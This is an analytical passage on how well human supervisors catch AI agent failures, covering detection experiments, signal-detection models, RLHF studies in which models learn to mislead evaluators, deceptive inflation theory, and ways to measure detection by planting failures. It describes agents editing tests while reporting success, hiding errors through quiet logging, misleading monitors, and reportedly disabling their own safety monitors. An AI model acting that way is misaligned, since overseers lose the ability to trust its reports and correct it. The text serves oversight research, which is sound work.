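*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested people reviewing web tasks that an agent had already finished. In an exploratory study, 12 participants recognised between 39% and 65% of wrong answers, depending on how the display summarised the agent's steps. Another 12 people then compared the ordinary record of the run with an improved display that listed the requirements and highlighted the evidence for each. The accuracy figures imply that they recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each display. Those who accepted a wrong answer were more confident with the improved display (4.8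 on a seven-point scale) than with the ordinary record (3.6).

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied people with no professional software background. In one condition, 34 participants approved or refused each of the 18 actions in an assistant's simulated day, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. They blocked 60% of the actions that went beyond the task and approved 94% of the actions it required.

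| Study | Supervised work | Items containing a failure | Failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Code from an agent | 4 of 6 (2 silent) | 39% of silent defects |
| *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, final study | Answers from a web agent | 4 of 8 | 54% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Actions awaiting approval | 6 of 12 | 45 to 76% |
| Yan | Actions awaiting approval | 7 of 18 | 60% |

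The last row mixes missed failures with differences of opinion. Yan's participants blocked a public post about the user's travels 79% of the time but a call to the airport to confirm a flight only 12% of the time. Each prompt described the action in plain language, so most people who approved the call presumably didn't mind it. The call is a failure when judged against the written task, but not if a failure is defined as an action this supervisor would have stopped.

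### Rare failures

Failures were far more common in these experiments than they should be in everyday use, and people tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Part of this is reasonable. A supervisor who expects few failures should demand stronger evidence before stepping in, because most odd-looking work will turn out to be sound. If a share π of sessions contain a failure, and missing one is R times as bad as a false intervention, the criterion that minimises the total cost is

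k = d′/2 + (1/d′) ln[(1 − π)/(πR)].

If d′ = 1.5 and R = 10, the best criterion is 0.68 when 10% of sessions contain a failure, and the supervisor catches 79% of failures (p = 0.79). When only 1% of sessions contain one, the best criterion rises to 2.28 and p falls to 0.22, even though the supervisor is just as able and attentive.

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner described the effect in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), and Wolfe and colleagues (2013) found it in newly trained airport screeners. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports the same pattern among people labelling data for AI systems. As targets became rarer, annotators missed more of them and raised fewer false alarms, as they would with a higher criterion. In one of its studies, annotators missed more than half of the targets when 10% of the items were targets. Combining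 more people's judgements didn't reduce the misses in that condition, because most people made the same mistake.

Labelling data is simpler than following an agent through a long task, but there is no obvious reason why the effect should be limited to labelling. The detection rates in the table are therefore more likely to be too high than too low for ordinary use. However, participants had little to lose, and someone whose own bank account or customer database is at stake may check more carefully than an unpaid volunteer in a simulation.

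### Tiredness and trust

People watching for occasional signals tend to detect fewer of them as time passes, a decline called the vigilance decrement. The experiments with agents are too short to show whether it affects supervisors over a working day. Yan's sessions lasted about 11 minutes on average, and Hossain and colleagues' lasted about 20. In the longer programming study, physiological arousal fell gradually, but participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. Between rounds, they saw how their first three solutions had actually performed, which may have taught them what to look for. Practice may also have helped.

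Reliable automation can make people less attentive even when they aren't tired. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises a review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), who traced complacency to people giving less attention to whatever they have automated. Wang and colleagues include an extreme case of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months and praised it in videos. On his fatal trip, Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time, despite 13 warnings.

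Supervisors who over-rely on agents often accept an answer because the process behind it looks sensible. In the exploratory study of web agents, half of the participants defended a wrong answer by saying the process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. That participant may have been right about the plan but missed an error in one of its steps.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) measured a related effect on 122 questions where a model had low confidence in its answer. Seeing the model's two leading answers made people much more accurate on the questions it had got right. It did not meaningfully help them on the questions the model had got wrong, where they adopted its incorrect answer more often than not. Because people were answering questions with the model's answers in view, the study tests reliance on advice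 more directly than supervision of an agent at work.

Repeated requests for approval can also make supervisors review less carefully. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and giving up on review when they were tired or short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. The log will show few objections from users who approve everything automatically or can't tell what a command will do, even when the agent fails.

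Fewer prompts would not necessarily lead to better decisions. Yan also tested a design in which people set rules beforehand and the assistant asked only about actions the rules didn't cover. This reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but participants approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% among those who approved or refused every action individually. The comparison is imperfect because the rules determined which actions people saw, and Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later. Still, the number of prompts was evidently not the main influence on people's decisions in sessions this short. Short sessions can't show whether fatigue builds over weeks, and the evidence that it does is mostly users' self-reports.

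### Expertise and the amount to read

Among the programmers, those who rated themselves advanced in Python fixed 57% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners, but understanding of the work is probably a better basis for choosing supervisors than heavy use of agents.

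Relying on agents may also erode this expertise. Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating routine work leaves people to watch for the unexpected while weakening the skills they need to do so. One person Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said that their coding skills were getting rusty because they generated everything with AI. If that is common, p could fall over several years even for a supervisor who stays careful.

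Experts are also limited by how much they can read. Participants in the web-agent studies found the records of a run long and repetitive. They tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and to miss errors elsewhere. In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median decision took 16 seconds with a conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the best display. At 33 seconds each, 200 approvals would take nearly two hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but include little about whether they realistically can.

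Better presentation may reduce the problem, but it doesn't remove it. Reviewers approved 33% of forbidden actions when they saw the full history in time order and 24% when the display combined the same facts into one statement of the consequence. The difference could be due to chance, since the adjusted 95% interval runs from 20 percentage points fewer approvals to 4 points more. For violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, reviewers approved 7 out of 30 with each display.

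A busy supervisor doesn't necessarily catch more failures. Programmers who fixed a silent defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Those who fixed it may have been reading or thinking, but the keyboard data can't confirm that. They also took nearly twice as long, though some of that time would have gone into repairing the defect.

### Undetected failures in incident reports

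Wang and colleagues coded "failure goes undetected" in 152 of their 695 incidents, or 22%. This figure can't be used as the share of failures that people miss because of how the incidents were collected.

Wang and colleagues built their corpus from 3,754 records in two public repositories of AI incidents, which rely largely on media reports. They searched these for the names of agent products, an "agentic" tag, and the words "agent" and "bot" in titles. After removing duplicates, they screened 950 candidates and excluded 255. They then checked 280 of the records that the search had not returned and found 23 that belonged in the corpus, which suggests that the search missed roughly 230 in total. None of the 23 required a new category, so the missed records matter less for their taxonomy than they would for a rate.

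A more serious problem is that the category covers only errors that eventually came to light, after they had affected later actions or other people. For example, the consulting firm Deloitte gave an Australian government department a report containing invented references and a made-up court quotation, and the case became public because an academic outside the firm spotted the errors. When a supervisor stops a failure before it does any harm, there is usually nothing for a journalist to report, and Wang and colleagues excluded candidates in which the agent had caused no actual failure or harm.

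The corpus alone can't show what share of failures people miss, because that depends on how likely missed failures are to enter a repository compared with noticed ones. For simplicity, the following estimates count the other 543 incidents as failures that someone noticed in time. If missed failures are as likely as noticed ones to enter, people miss 22% of all failures. If they are only a tenth as likely, because most never come to light, people miss 74%. If they are ten times as likely, because failures caught early rarely make the news, people miss 3%.

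The split by autonomy has the same weakness. The undetected category appears in 114 of the 453 incidents (25%) where a person took part in each of the agent's contributions, and in 38 of the 242 (16%) where the agent worked more independently. This difference doesn't show that people notice more when they are less involved, because failures in unattended work may be less likely to surface, and the independent agents in the corpus are mostly more recent. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusions from differences between the counts.

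### When better agents get less attention

If supervisors miss a larger share of failures when failures are rare, and relax when an agent seems reliable, then improving the agent will lower both the failure rate λ and the probability p that a supervisor catches a failure. Suppose failures fall from 20 to 10 per 1,000 sessions while p falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Logged interventions fall from 20 × 0.8 = 16 to 10 × 0.4 = 4, so failures appear to have fallen by a factor of four when they have only halved. Meanwhile, the number of failures missed, and so left in the finished work, rises from 4 to 6. In this example, missed failures increase whenever p drops below 0.6.

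Here p changes in proportion to λ, so the count changes with the square of λ. The count therefore exaggerates both improvement and decline, and an agent that gets worse will appear to get much worse as its supervisor becomes alert again.

The earlier formula for the best criterion gives a rough idea of the effect's possible size. With R = 10 and d′ = 1.5, p falls from 0.38 to 0.22 as the share of sessions with a failure drops from 2% to 1%, and the number of failures stopped falls by a factor of 3.5. With d′ = 2.5, where failures are much easier to see, p falls only from 0.73 to 0.63, and the factor is 2.3. A change of criterion can therefore distort the trend badly when failures are subtle, but only mildly when they are obvious. A drop in p from 0.8 to 0.4 would probably also require the supervisor to look less often or less carefully.

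For AI agents, this feedback is plausible but not established. A direct test would vary how often the agent failed and measure how much people caught, and none of the four experiments in the table did this. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that there is still a lack of formal research on how developers oversee agents. Interviews support the idea, though. One regular AI user told Dissanayake and colleagues, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

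Their experiment comes closest to measuring how quickly supervisors lose caution after a visible failure. When a silent defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When one correct task came in between, they fixed 1 of 11. That would be a remarkably fast loss of caution. The difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty, but the second group had only six people. Across the whole study, participants fixed 39% of silent defects before a visible failure and 40% after one. Because the effect appeared only in the small comparison, it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

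Other evidence suggests that supervision can make people more careful. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested websites with dark patterns, designs that push people into choices they don't intend. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for them when supervising an agent, largely because they stopped the task whenever the agent did something unexpected, in effect using a low criterion. But they also focused on the agent's chosen path and became less aware of the rest of the page, so this caution may not extend to failures elsewhere. The higher interruption rate among Anthropic's experienced users may also reflect closer attention.

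## How an agent can change what its supervisor notices

A supervisor equally alert to two agents can still catch most of one agent's failures and few of the other's. The failures may look different, the agents may describe their work differently, or one agent may do more of its work out of the supervisor's sight. The detection probability p then depends partly on the agent, so an agent can receive fewer interventions without failing less often.

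More plausible errors are harder to recognise. Two coding agents might each write a program to correct the shop's invoice dates, one that crashes on the first invoice and one that goes wrong only on 29 February. The second error looks more like sound work, which in signal detection terms means a smaller d′. If d′ drops from 1.5 to 0.75 while the criterion k stays at 1, p falls from 0.69 to 0.40, even though the supervisor is no more trusting.

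An agent's reports affect where the supervisor looks. In the invoice session, the agent could have finished by truthfully reporting that the dates were right and all tests passed, and a developer who relied on that report would have had no reason to look for an edited test. A false report can also reassure a supervisor who has looked and has doubts. Agents can mislead monitoring software too. In a retrospective test described in September 2026, Anthropic found that an agent's stated reasoning misled one automated monitor.

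A supervisor cannot recognise a failure in actions they do not see, as with the customer addresses on the other server. An agent with access to more tools and machines is likely to take more of these unseen actions, even if it approaches its tasks as before.

An agent can do all of this without intending to deceive. For example, most testers will miss a failure that occurs once every four years, whether or not the program's author intended it.

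### Choosing the agent with the fewest interventions

Under the thinned Poisson model, the expected count is λpT, so halving p lowers it as much as halving λ. Suppose a team runs its current agent and two possible replacements for 1,000 sessions each, with no false interventions.

| Agent | Failures | p | Logged interventions | Missed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80 | 0.5 | 40 | 40 |
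| Replacement A | 40 | 0.5 | 20 | 20 |
| Replacement B | 80 | 0.25 | 20 | 60 |

A team that chooses by intervention count has no reason to prefer A to B, although B leaves three times as many failures in the finished work. B also leaves 20 more failures than the current agent, but its lower count makes it look like an improvement.

With many versions to choose from, the result depends on how much λ and p differ between them. Suppose λ and p vary independently and are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, with standard deviations a and b. If the chosen version's expected count is half the typical one, its failure rate will typically be lower by a factor of 2^(a²/(a²+b²)) and its p by a factor of 2^(b²/(a²+b²)). If the current agent is typical and a and b are equal, the chosen version has about 57 failures and the supervisor misses 37 of them, slightly fewer than the 40 missed with the current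 agent. If p varies twice as much as λ, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.4, the chosen version has about 70 failures and the supervisor misses 50. Most of the apparent gain then comes from worse detection. In practice, some of the gain will also be luck, because the lowest of several counts is usually low partly by chance.

Training an agent with a penalty for each intervention creates the same incentive, but there are far more chances to reduce the count than when a team chooses between three versions, because training makes many small changes and keeps those that reduce the penalty. This can lower p even if neither the developers nor the agent aims to do so.

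A fall in p is most likely when the agent can do little to lower λ because it lacks the skill or information to get the task right. It is also more likely when supervisors must judge quickly by appearance, and when nothing that happens after the session affects the score.

Later checks can remove the incentive if they affect the score strongly enough. Suppose an audit or a task outcome, such as a crash, reveals some missed failures. Let c be the chance that it reveals a given one, multiplied by how heavily that failure then counts compared with an intervention. The average penalty per failure is

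p + c(1 − p).

With c = 0, this is just p. With c = 1, it equals 1 whatever p is, so only a lower failure rate improves the score. In the example, c = 0.1 gives A a total penalty of 22 and B 26, while c = 0.5 gives them 30 and 50. The better agent now scores better in both cases, but with c = 0.1 the current agent's penalty is 44, so switching to B still looks like a large improvement. If a check finds only one missed failure in ten, each one it finds has to count ten times as much as an intervention before lowering p stops improving the score.

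The check must also be able to find failures that the supervisor couldn't. A second reader who had the same screen and few minutes would probably accept the same plausible errors. Task outcomes can reveal failures that eventually break something, but they wouldn't reveal the copied addresses.

### Training on human approval

An early experiment on this effect used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people judge a model's outputs, developers build an automatic reward that imitates those judgements, and training adjusts the model to earn more of the reward. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after RLHF. The models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024, and answered questions or wrote short programs instead of carrying out long tasks as agents.

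For the question task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (pieces of words), chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained one version with a judge model built for this task and another with a general judge model built from people's preferences between chatbot answers. For the programming task, they rewarded the model if its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

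Thirty-five of the evaluators were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who had three minutes per question. The other ten were students with Python experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. Each task used 250 questions. Evaluators earned more for correct verdicts, never saw the same question twice and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

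After training, people approved more of the outputs in all three set-ups, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape behaviour, reports that correctness fell by 1.8 percentage points for the general judge. The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong output on questions that both versions of the model got wrong. In the last column, rejecting a wrong output counts as an intervention.

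| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs accepted | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific judge | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 0.59 → 0.35 |
| Questions, general judge | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 0.53 → 0.30 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 0.70 → 0.52 |

On these questions, the number of justified rejections in a log would have fallen by 26 to 44% even though failures did not fall. With the task-specific judge, the evaluators' verdicts on the trained model were wrong 58.5% of the time, worse than chance.

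The evaluators used the full three minutes on questions for both versions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), so less effort doesn't explain the change. The errors had become more plausible. The original model sometimes argued for one answer and ended up defending the other, while the trained model argued consistently for the wrong one. The trained model's faulty programs contained fewer of the common slips that evaluators looked for first, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The reward for programming was itself a test of whether the program worked, so this result also shows that an outcome check can fail if it covers only easy cases.

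Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness, using the right answers and the full set of programming tests. This raised correctness, and it increased acceptance of wrong outputs much less than the other rewards did. But approval rose only slightly or fell. On the question task, this was because the model learned to choose better answers but not to explain them convincingly. Someone judging the models by approval alone might have preferred the ones that had learned to persuade.

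Later work casts doubt on how much of this would happen in ordinary training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the judge models never saw the passage that the questions were about. The model in training saw only the beginning of the passage, which in 86 to 88% of cases didn't contain enough information to determine the answer. The model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the judge models couldn't have rewarded it for doing so.

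They first reproduced the original pattern for the general judge, in which reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer model that could read that much text, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in accuracy, but the original pattern also depended on the older model or the way it was prompted.

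In this partial replication, Chandna and colleagues retrained models in only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. They found that roughly a third of the programming problem descriptions had been cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect in programming. They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and say this has happened in products trained on user feedback.

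*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique posted on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original team defending the set-up as realistic. They argue that popular training software often shortens long inputs and that many companies can't afford to train on full documents. They withheld the passage from the judge because people with limited time can't check a long source for every answer either.

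That defence is reasonable for the judge but weaker for the model in training, since few developers would knowingly train a model on questions it has no means of answering. People did accept more wrong outputs from these models, but the critique changes what that result is evidence for. The question task shows what can happen when a model can't learn to answer correctly and its judge can't check the answers. The partial replication suggests that much of the incentive to persuade disappears when the model can learn to answer correctly. An agent working near the limit of its abilities for a supervisor who sees only a summary is closer to the original set-up than to the corrected one.

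*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after RLHF, the share of responses with a perfect rating rose by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, all four kinds of misleading language that the paper measured also became more common. One was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, as in the report that all tests passed. These results show that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together, but the ratings don't measure how many errors people catch.

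*The Policy Cliff* interprets the results from Wen and colleagues as a sudden jump from one style of answering to another. If so, p could fall abruptly after a small change in training. The paper offers no new measurements of human evaluators, so the problems with the original training also apply to its interpretation.

### Feedback from people who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) proves a more general result about feedback from people who can't see everything an agent does. In one example, an agent installs software while the user sees only a log. The version below uses invented values.

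Suppose an agent's attempt to install a package works half the time. A working package is worth 10 to the user, an untouched system 0, and a logged failure −2. An unlogged failure is worth −6, because the user finds out later and has to trace the cause. The agent can use full logging or quiet logging, which records successes but not errors. When the package isn't in the log, the user thinks there is a 10% chance that the installation failed and a 90% chance that the agent never tried. The user therefore estimates the value of this outcome as 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6.

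| Choice | True average value | Average value to someone who sees the log |
|---|---|---|
| Full logging | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4 | 4 |
| Quiet logging | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−0.6) = 4.7 |

Training on this user's feedback favours quiet logging, although it is worth half as much as full logging. If the user steps in whenever the log reports an error, switching to quiet logging cuts interventions from 50 to 0 per 100 installations, but just as many installations fail. A more suspicious user would correctly judge full logging to be better if they put the chance of a hidden failure above one in three whenever the log reported no error.

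For the general result, let J be the true average value of an agent's way of acting and J_obs its average value as the evaluator sees it. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the work and E⁻ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻.

For quiet logging, this gives 4.7 = 2 + 2.7 − 0. Suppose training finds the behaviour that looks best, but it isn't truly best, and the truly best behaviour doesn't look best. The trained behaviour then has a higher J_obs and a lower J than the truly best one, so its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. Either the evaluator overestimates the trained behaviour more than it does the truly best one, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which in this situation counts as overjustification. Both can happen together.

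Overjustification is less obviously a problem. The agent spends effort on looking good that would have been better spent on the task. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting explaining last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Such an agent might draw fewer false interventions and still do worse work, so even a fall in false interventions isn't always an improvement.

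The equation is hard to dispute, so the result's relevance depends on its assumptions. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observations. It also assumes that the evaluator makes unlimited comparisons, choosing the option that looks better with a probability that depends on how much better it looks. It further assumes that the training method treats the evaluator as if they saw everything. Lang and colleagues concede that real people's choices don't fit this pattern exactly, but they expect the problem to be at least as bad as a result.

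The theorem also assumes that the evaluator's beliefs stay fixed while the agent changes. In the example, a user who learned that the agent now always used quiet logging would read a silent log as a failure, and quiet logging would lose its advantage. Supervisors who learn how their agent behaves may therefore avoid part of the problem, but they first have to discover the hidden failures. The model also leaves out anything the agent tells the evaluator about its own work, so false reports, such as telling someone that their investments are growing when they aren't, could add to the effect. The theorem gives the direction of the error but not its size, which could be trivial.

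Lang and colleagues also tested a training method that accounts for what the evaluator can and can't see. It found the best action in three of four small simulated cases, once by what they regard as luck, while ordinary training found it in none. The method requires knowing what the evaluator believes when they see a given log, which is hard to establish for real people. Even with that knowledge, the feedback may lack some information. For example, if a successful installation looks the same with either kind of logging, no amount of feedback can show that the user would have preferred full logging.

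### Evidence of an intention to deceive

Under the definition Lang and colleagues use, an agent deceives if it systematically causes false beliefs in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not it intends to. Someone claiming that the agent intends to deceive would also have to show that it represents what the supervisor can see or will believe, and that it acts as it does because of the effect on the supervisor.

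Investigators can test whether an agent is deliberately hiding failures by repeating the same task and changing only what the agent has reason to believe about supervision. If it conceals failures only when it expects concealment to succeed, and keeps doing so even when this makes its work on the task worse, an honest mistake becomes an unlikely explanation. Investigators can also correct a belief that would excuse the behaviour and see whether the behaviour stops. These tests would give better evidence than a high rate of missed failures, which doesn't show deliberate concealment. A false report alone doesn't show it either, since an agent can be wrong about its own work.

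The agent's explanation is weak evidence either way. Anthropic concluded that it should not have made strong claims about what a model believed based on the model's statements alone. It then reran the model from points in the record with the evidence changed, and examined the model's internal activity. In the incidents it investigated, it found a tendency to interpret evidence in ways that justified continuing the task, but no attempts to evade oversight.

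A model's internal activity is not yet a reliable guide to its intentions. One detector that reads this activity had almost perfectly identified faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance when Wen and colleagues tried it on their own model. The two models may have differed in something like intention, or the detector may have picked up traces of the deliberate training that are unrelated to intention.

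Even developers with full access to an agent can be unable to tell why it weakened its monitoring. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened internal monitoring, according to CNA's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. The company could not yet say whether the agents had followed instructions overzealously or tended to evade monitoring.

The reliability of a measured p depends on why the supervisor misses failures. If the agent's failures are merely hard to see, a value of p measured on one batch of work should hold for similar work. If the agent adjusts its behaviour to what it thinks the supervisor can see, p may be much lower wherever the agent doesn't expect anyone to check.

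## Measuring detection with planted failures and second reviewers

A team can estimate the detection probability p by planting failures and counting how many the supervisor notices. It can also ask a second person to review the same work and check how many of that person's findings the supervisor had also caught. Both methods tend to overestimate p, because failures that are easy to invent or to find twice are often easy to notice.

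### How to plant failures

1. List the types of failure that matter under the chosen reference standard, including things the agent should have done and didn't. For the invoice task, the list might contain a change to the wrong module, an edited test, customer data copied to an exposed server, and a missing backup.
2. Insert examples into real sessions, at about the rate and in the kinds of place where such failures would occur naturally. Each should come with whatever the agent would normally have reported. An edited test, for instance, should come with the message that all tests passed.
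3. Make them harmless. The customer addresses can be invented, and software can hold back a planted command even if the supervisor approves it. Someone must also remove every planted change before anyone uses the work.
4. Keep the supervisor from knowing which failures are planted. They may know that the team does this from time to time, but not when.
5. Count a planted failure as noticed only if the supervisor's intervention was a response to it. Then take these interventions out of the log before using it to count real failures.

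Suppose a team plants 40 failures and the supervisor notices 28. The estimate of p is 28/40 = 0.70, with a 95% interval of about 0.55 to 0.82 by the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a range for a proportion. If the supervisor also made 14 genuine interventions over the same period, there were about 14/0.70 = 20 real failures, or 17 to 26 across the interval. That range includes only the uncertainty in p. The number of failures a supervisor catches also varies by chance. With 20 failures and p known to be exactly 0.70, anywhere from 10 to 18 catches would be unsurprising.

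Planting 160 failures would roughly halve the width of the interval for p, to between 0.62 and 0.77 if the supervisor again noticed 70%. But at one planted failure per 100 sessions, this would take 16,000 sessions. Planting more often saves time but raises p itself, because people catch more failures when failures are common. In the earlier example, doubling the share of sessions with a failure from 1% to 2% raises p from 0.22 to 0.38. A p measured during the weeks of planting would therefore be too high for the weeks before and after.

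Step 5 matters because a wary supervisor will sometimes step in during a session with a planted failure without noticing the failure. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers made AI agents' tools malfunction. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, and in 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. But they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked. If these false alarms were equally common in the faulty trials and unrelated to the fault, the agents noticed only (0.588 − 0.268)/(1 − 0.268), or about 44%, of the wrong values.

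### What airports have learned

Many airports plant failures every day using threat image projection (TIP), which adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, typically for 1 to 4% of bags, and records whether the screener reports it. The screener learns straight away whether the item was planted and, if it was, checks the bag again without it. Airports use TIP partly to keep screeners alert, because real threats are rare. The extra alertness helps if planting never stops, but it causes error if a team plants failures for only a month and applies the measured detection rate to the whole year.

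The best test of whether planted items measure real detection comes from a European airport. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed almost 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 screeners over four years, and compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests in which people recruited by the airport tried to take real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the planted images had nearly 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

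But screeners found only 79% of the items in the covert tests, a lower rate than for planted images. TIP can therefore be used to rank screeners, but it overstates how much they catch, and correcting an intervention count requires the actual detection rate. A team that believed p was 0.90 when it was 0.79 would expect 10 missed failures in every 100 when there were 21. Even 79% may overstate how often screeners catch real smugglers, since the airport chose the items and hiding places for the covert tests.

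*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) found that screeners rated 34% of 600 planted images as showing either a visible flaw, such as a bomb that seems to pass through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The visible flaws seem to have little effect on detection. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 other screeners on the same images and estimated that without the flaws, the share of planted items missed at the airport would rise only from 11.7 to 12.8%. Leaving out images of uncluttered bags had a much larger effect, lowering detection by about 10 percentage points.

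For agents, this suggests that where a team plants a failure matters more than small signs that the failure is fake. A copied customer file is easier to notice in a session with five actions than in one with 500, so a team that plants failures mainly in short, tidy sessions will overestimate p.

Planted failures also become less useful over time. Screeners in the study by Buser and colleagues caught a growing share of planted images over the four years, perhaps because they improved or because they came to recognise the roughly 1,000 stored items, of which the airport replaced at least 10% a year. Most screeners also approached a perfect score, which made them harder to tell apart. In the first half-year, 93 planted images per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, the usual minimum for a rough comparison between people. By the last half-year, it took 189. Few people who supervise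 agents will see that many planted failures, so most teams will have to use an average over all their supervisors.

### Planted errors in software and in papers

Software engineers call the method error seeding. Harlan Mills of IBM proposed it in the early 1970s. Engineers put known bugs into a program before testing starts, then use the share that testers find to estimate how many original bugs remain. The arithmetic is the same as in the example above. Engineers often struggle to make the seeded bugs resemble the original ones. Swapping a plus for a minus is easy, but many real bugs come from misunderstanding what the program was supposed to do, and these are hard to imitate.

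Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, ran into this problem when testing AI systems that review scientific papers. AI models found his first set of errors too easily for the test to be useful. To make harder ones, he often had to delete information instead of inserting a mistake, for example by removing the sentence that explained how a study had calculated its main measure. He tested 11 systems on 100 of these harder errors, spread over ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. A team that plants only wrong actions by an agent, and never a missing step, could overlook the same weakness in its supervisors.

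Detection rates differ too much between reviewers for a team to use a rate measured for someone else's. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), two AI reviewers tuned for machine-learning papers caught less than 3% of planted errors even in that field. On 177 errors planted in astrophysics papers, they caught at most 2.3%, while the best system caught about 71%. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM)* (2025), researchers swapped entries in a table of data from published studies. A language model that checked the table detected none of the 40 wrong cells and cited page numbers as the source of the wrong entries.

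*To Err Is Human* (2025) contains the figures needed to correct a real count. An AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and researchers confirmed 263 of them. The checker also found 60% of 90 mistakes the researchers had planted. If planted and natural mistakes were equally easy to find, the 60 papers contained 263/0.60 ≈ 440 mistakes, or between 380 and 530 given the uncertainty in the 60%.

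That calculation also assumes the planted mistakes had the same mix of types as the natural ones. The checker found 67% of planted mistakes in formulas but only 54% of those in cross-references. The mix matters even more with the tool faults described earlier. Four explicit errors for every plausible wrong value would give an overall detection rate of 0.85, and the reverse ratio would give 0.65.

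A team can avoid guessing the mix of failure types by correcting each type separately. Suppose the supervisor notices 90% of planted obvious failures and 20% of planted subtle ones. If 12 of the 14 genuine interventions concerned obvious failures and two concerned subtle ones, the estimate is 12/0.9 + 2/0.2, or about 23 failures, 10 of them subtle. Litvak considers a similar correction for reviews of papers and points out that it fails for types of error that nobody catches. If the supervisor never notices a type of failure, the log has no entries of that type to scale up.

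Correcting by type doesn't fix the main weakness, which is that a planted failure may be easier to notice than a natural one of the same type. If natural failures are only half as likely to be noticed, p is 0.35 instead of 0.70, and 14 interventions imply 40 failures instead of 20. It is therefore safer to treat 20 as a low estimate. Replaying the same agent's real failures, such as those found through audits or customer complaints, should narrow the gap because they contain details that nobody would think to invent. But somebody eventually found all of these failures, so they probably still underrepresent the ones that are hardest to notice.

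### Two independent reviewers

Using a second reviewer avoids the problem of realism because both reviewers look for the agent's own failures rather than planted ones. They review the same work against the same standard, without seeing each other's findings. A third person then matches the findings that refer to the same failure. If one reviewer is the supervisor, the other should see what the agent did up to each intervention but not the intervention itself.

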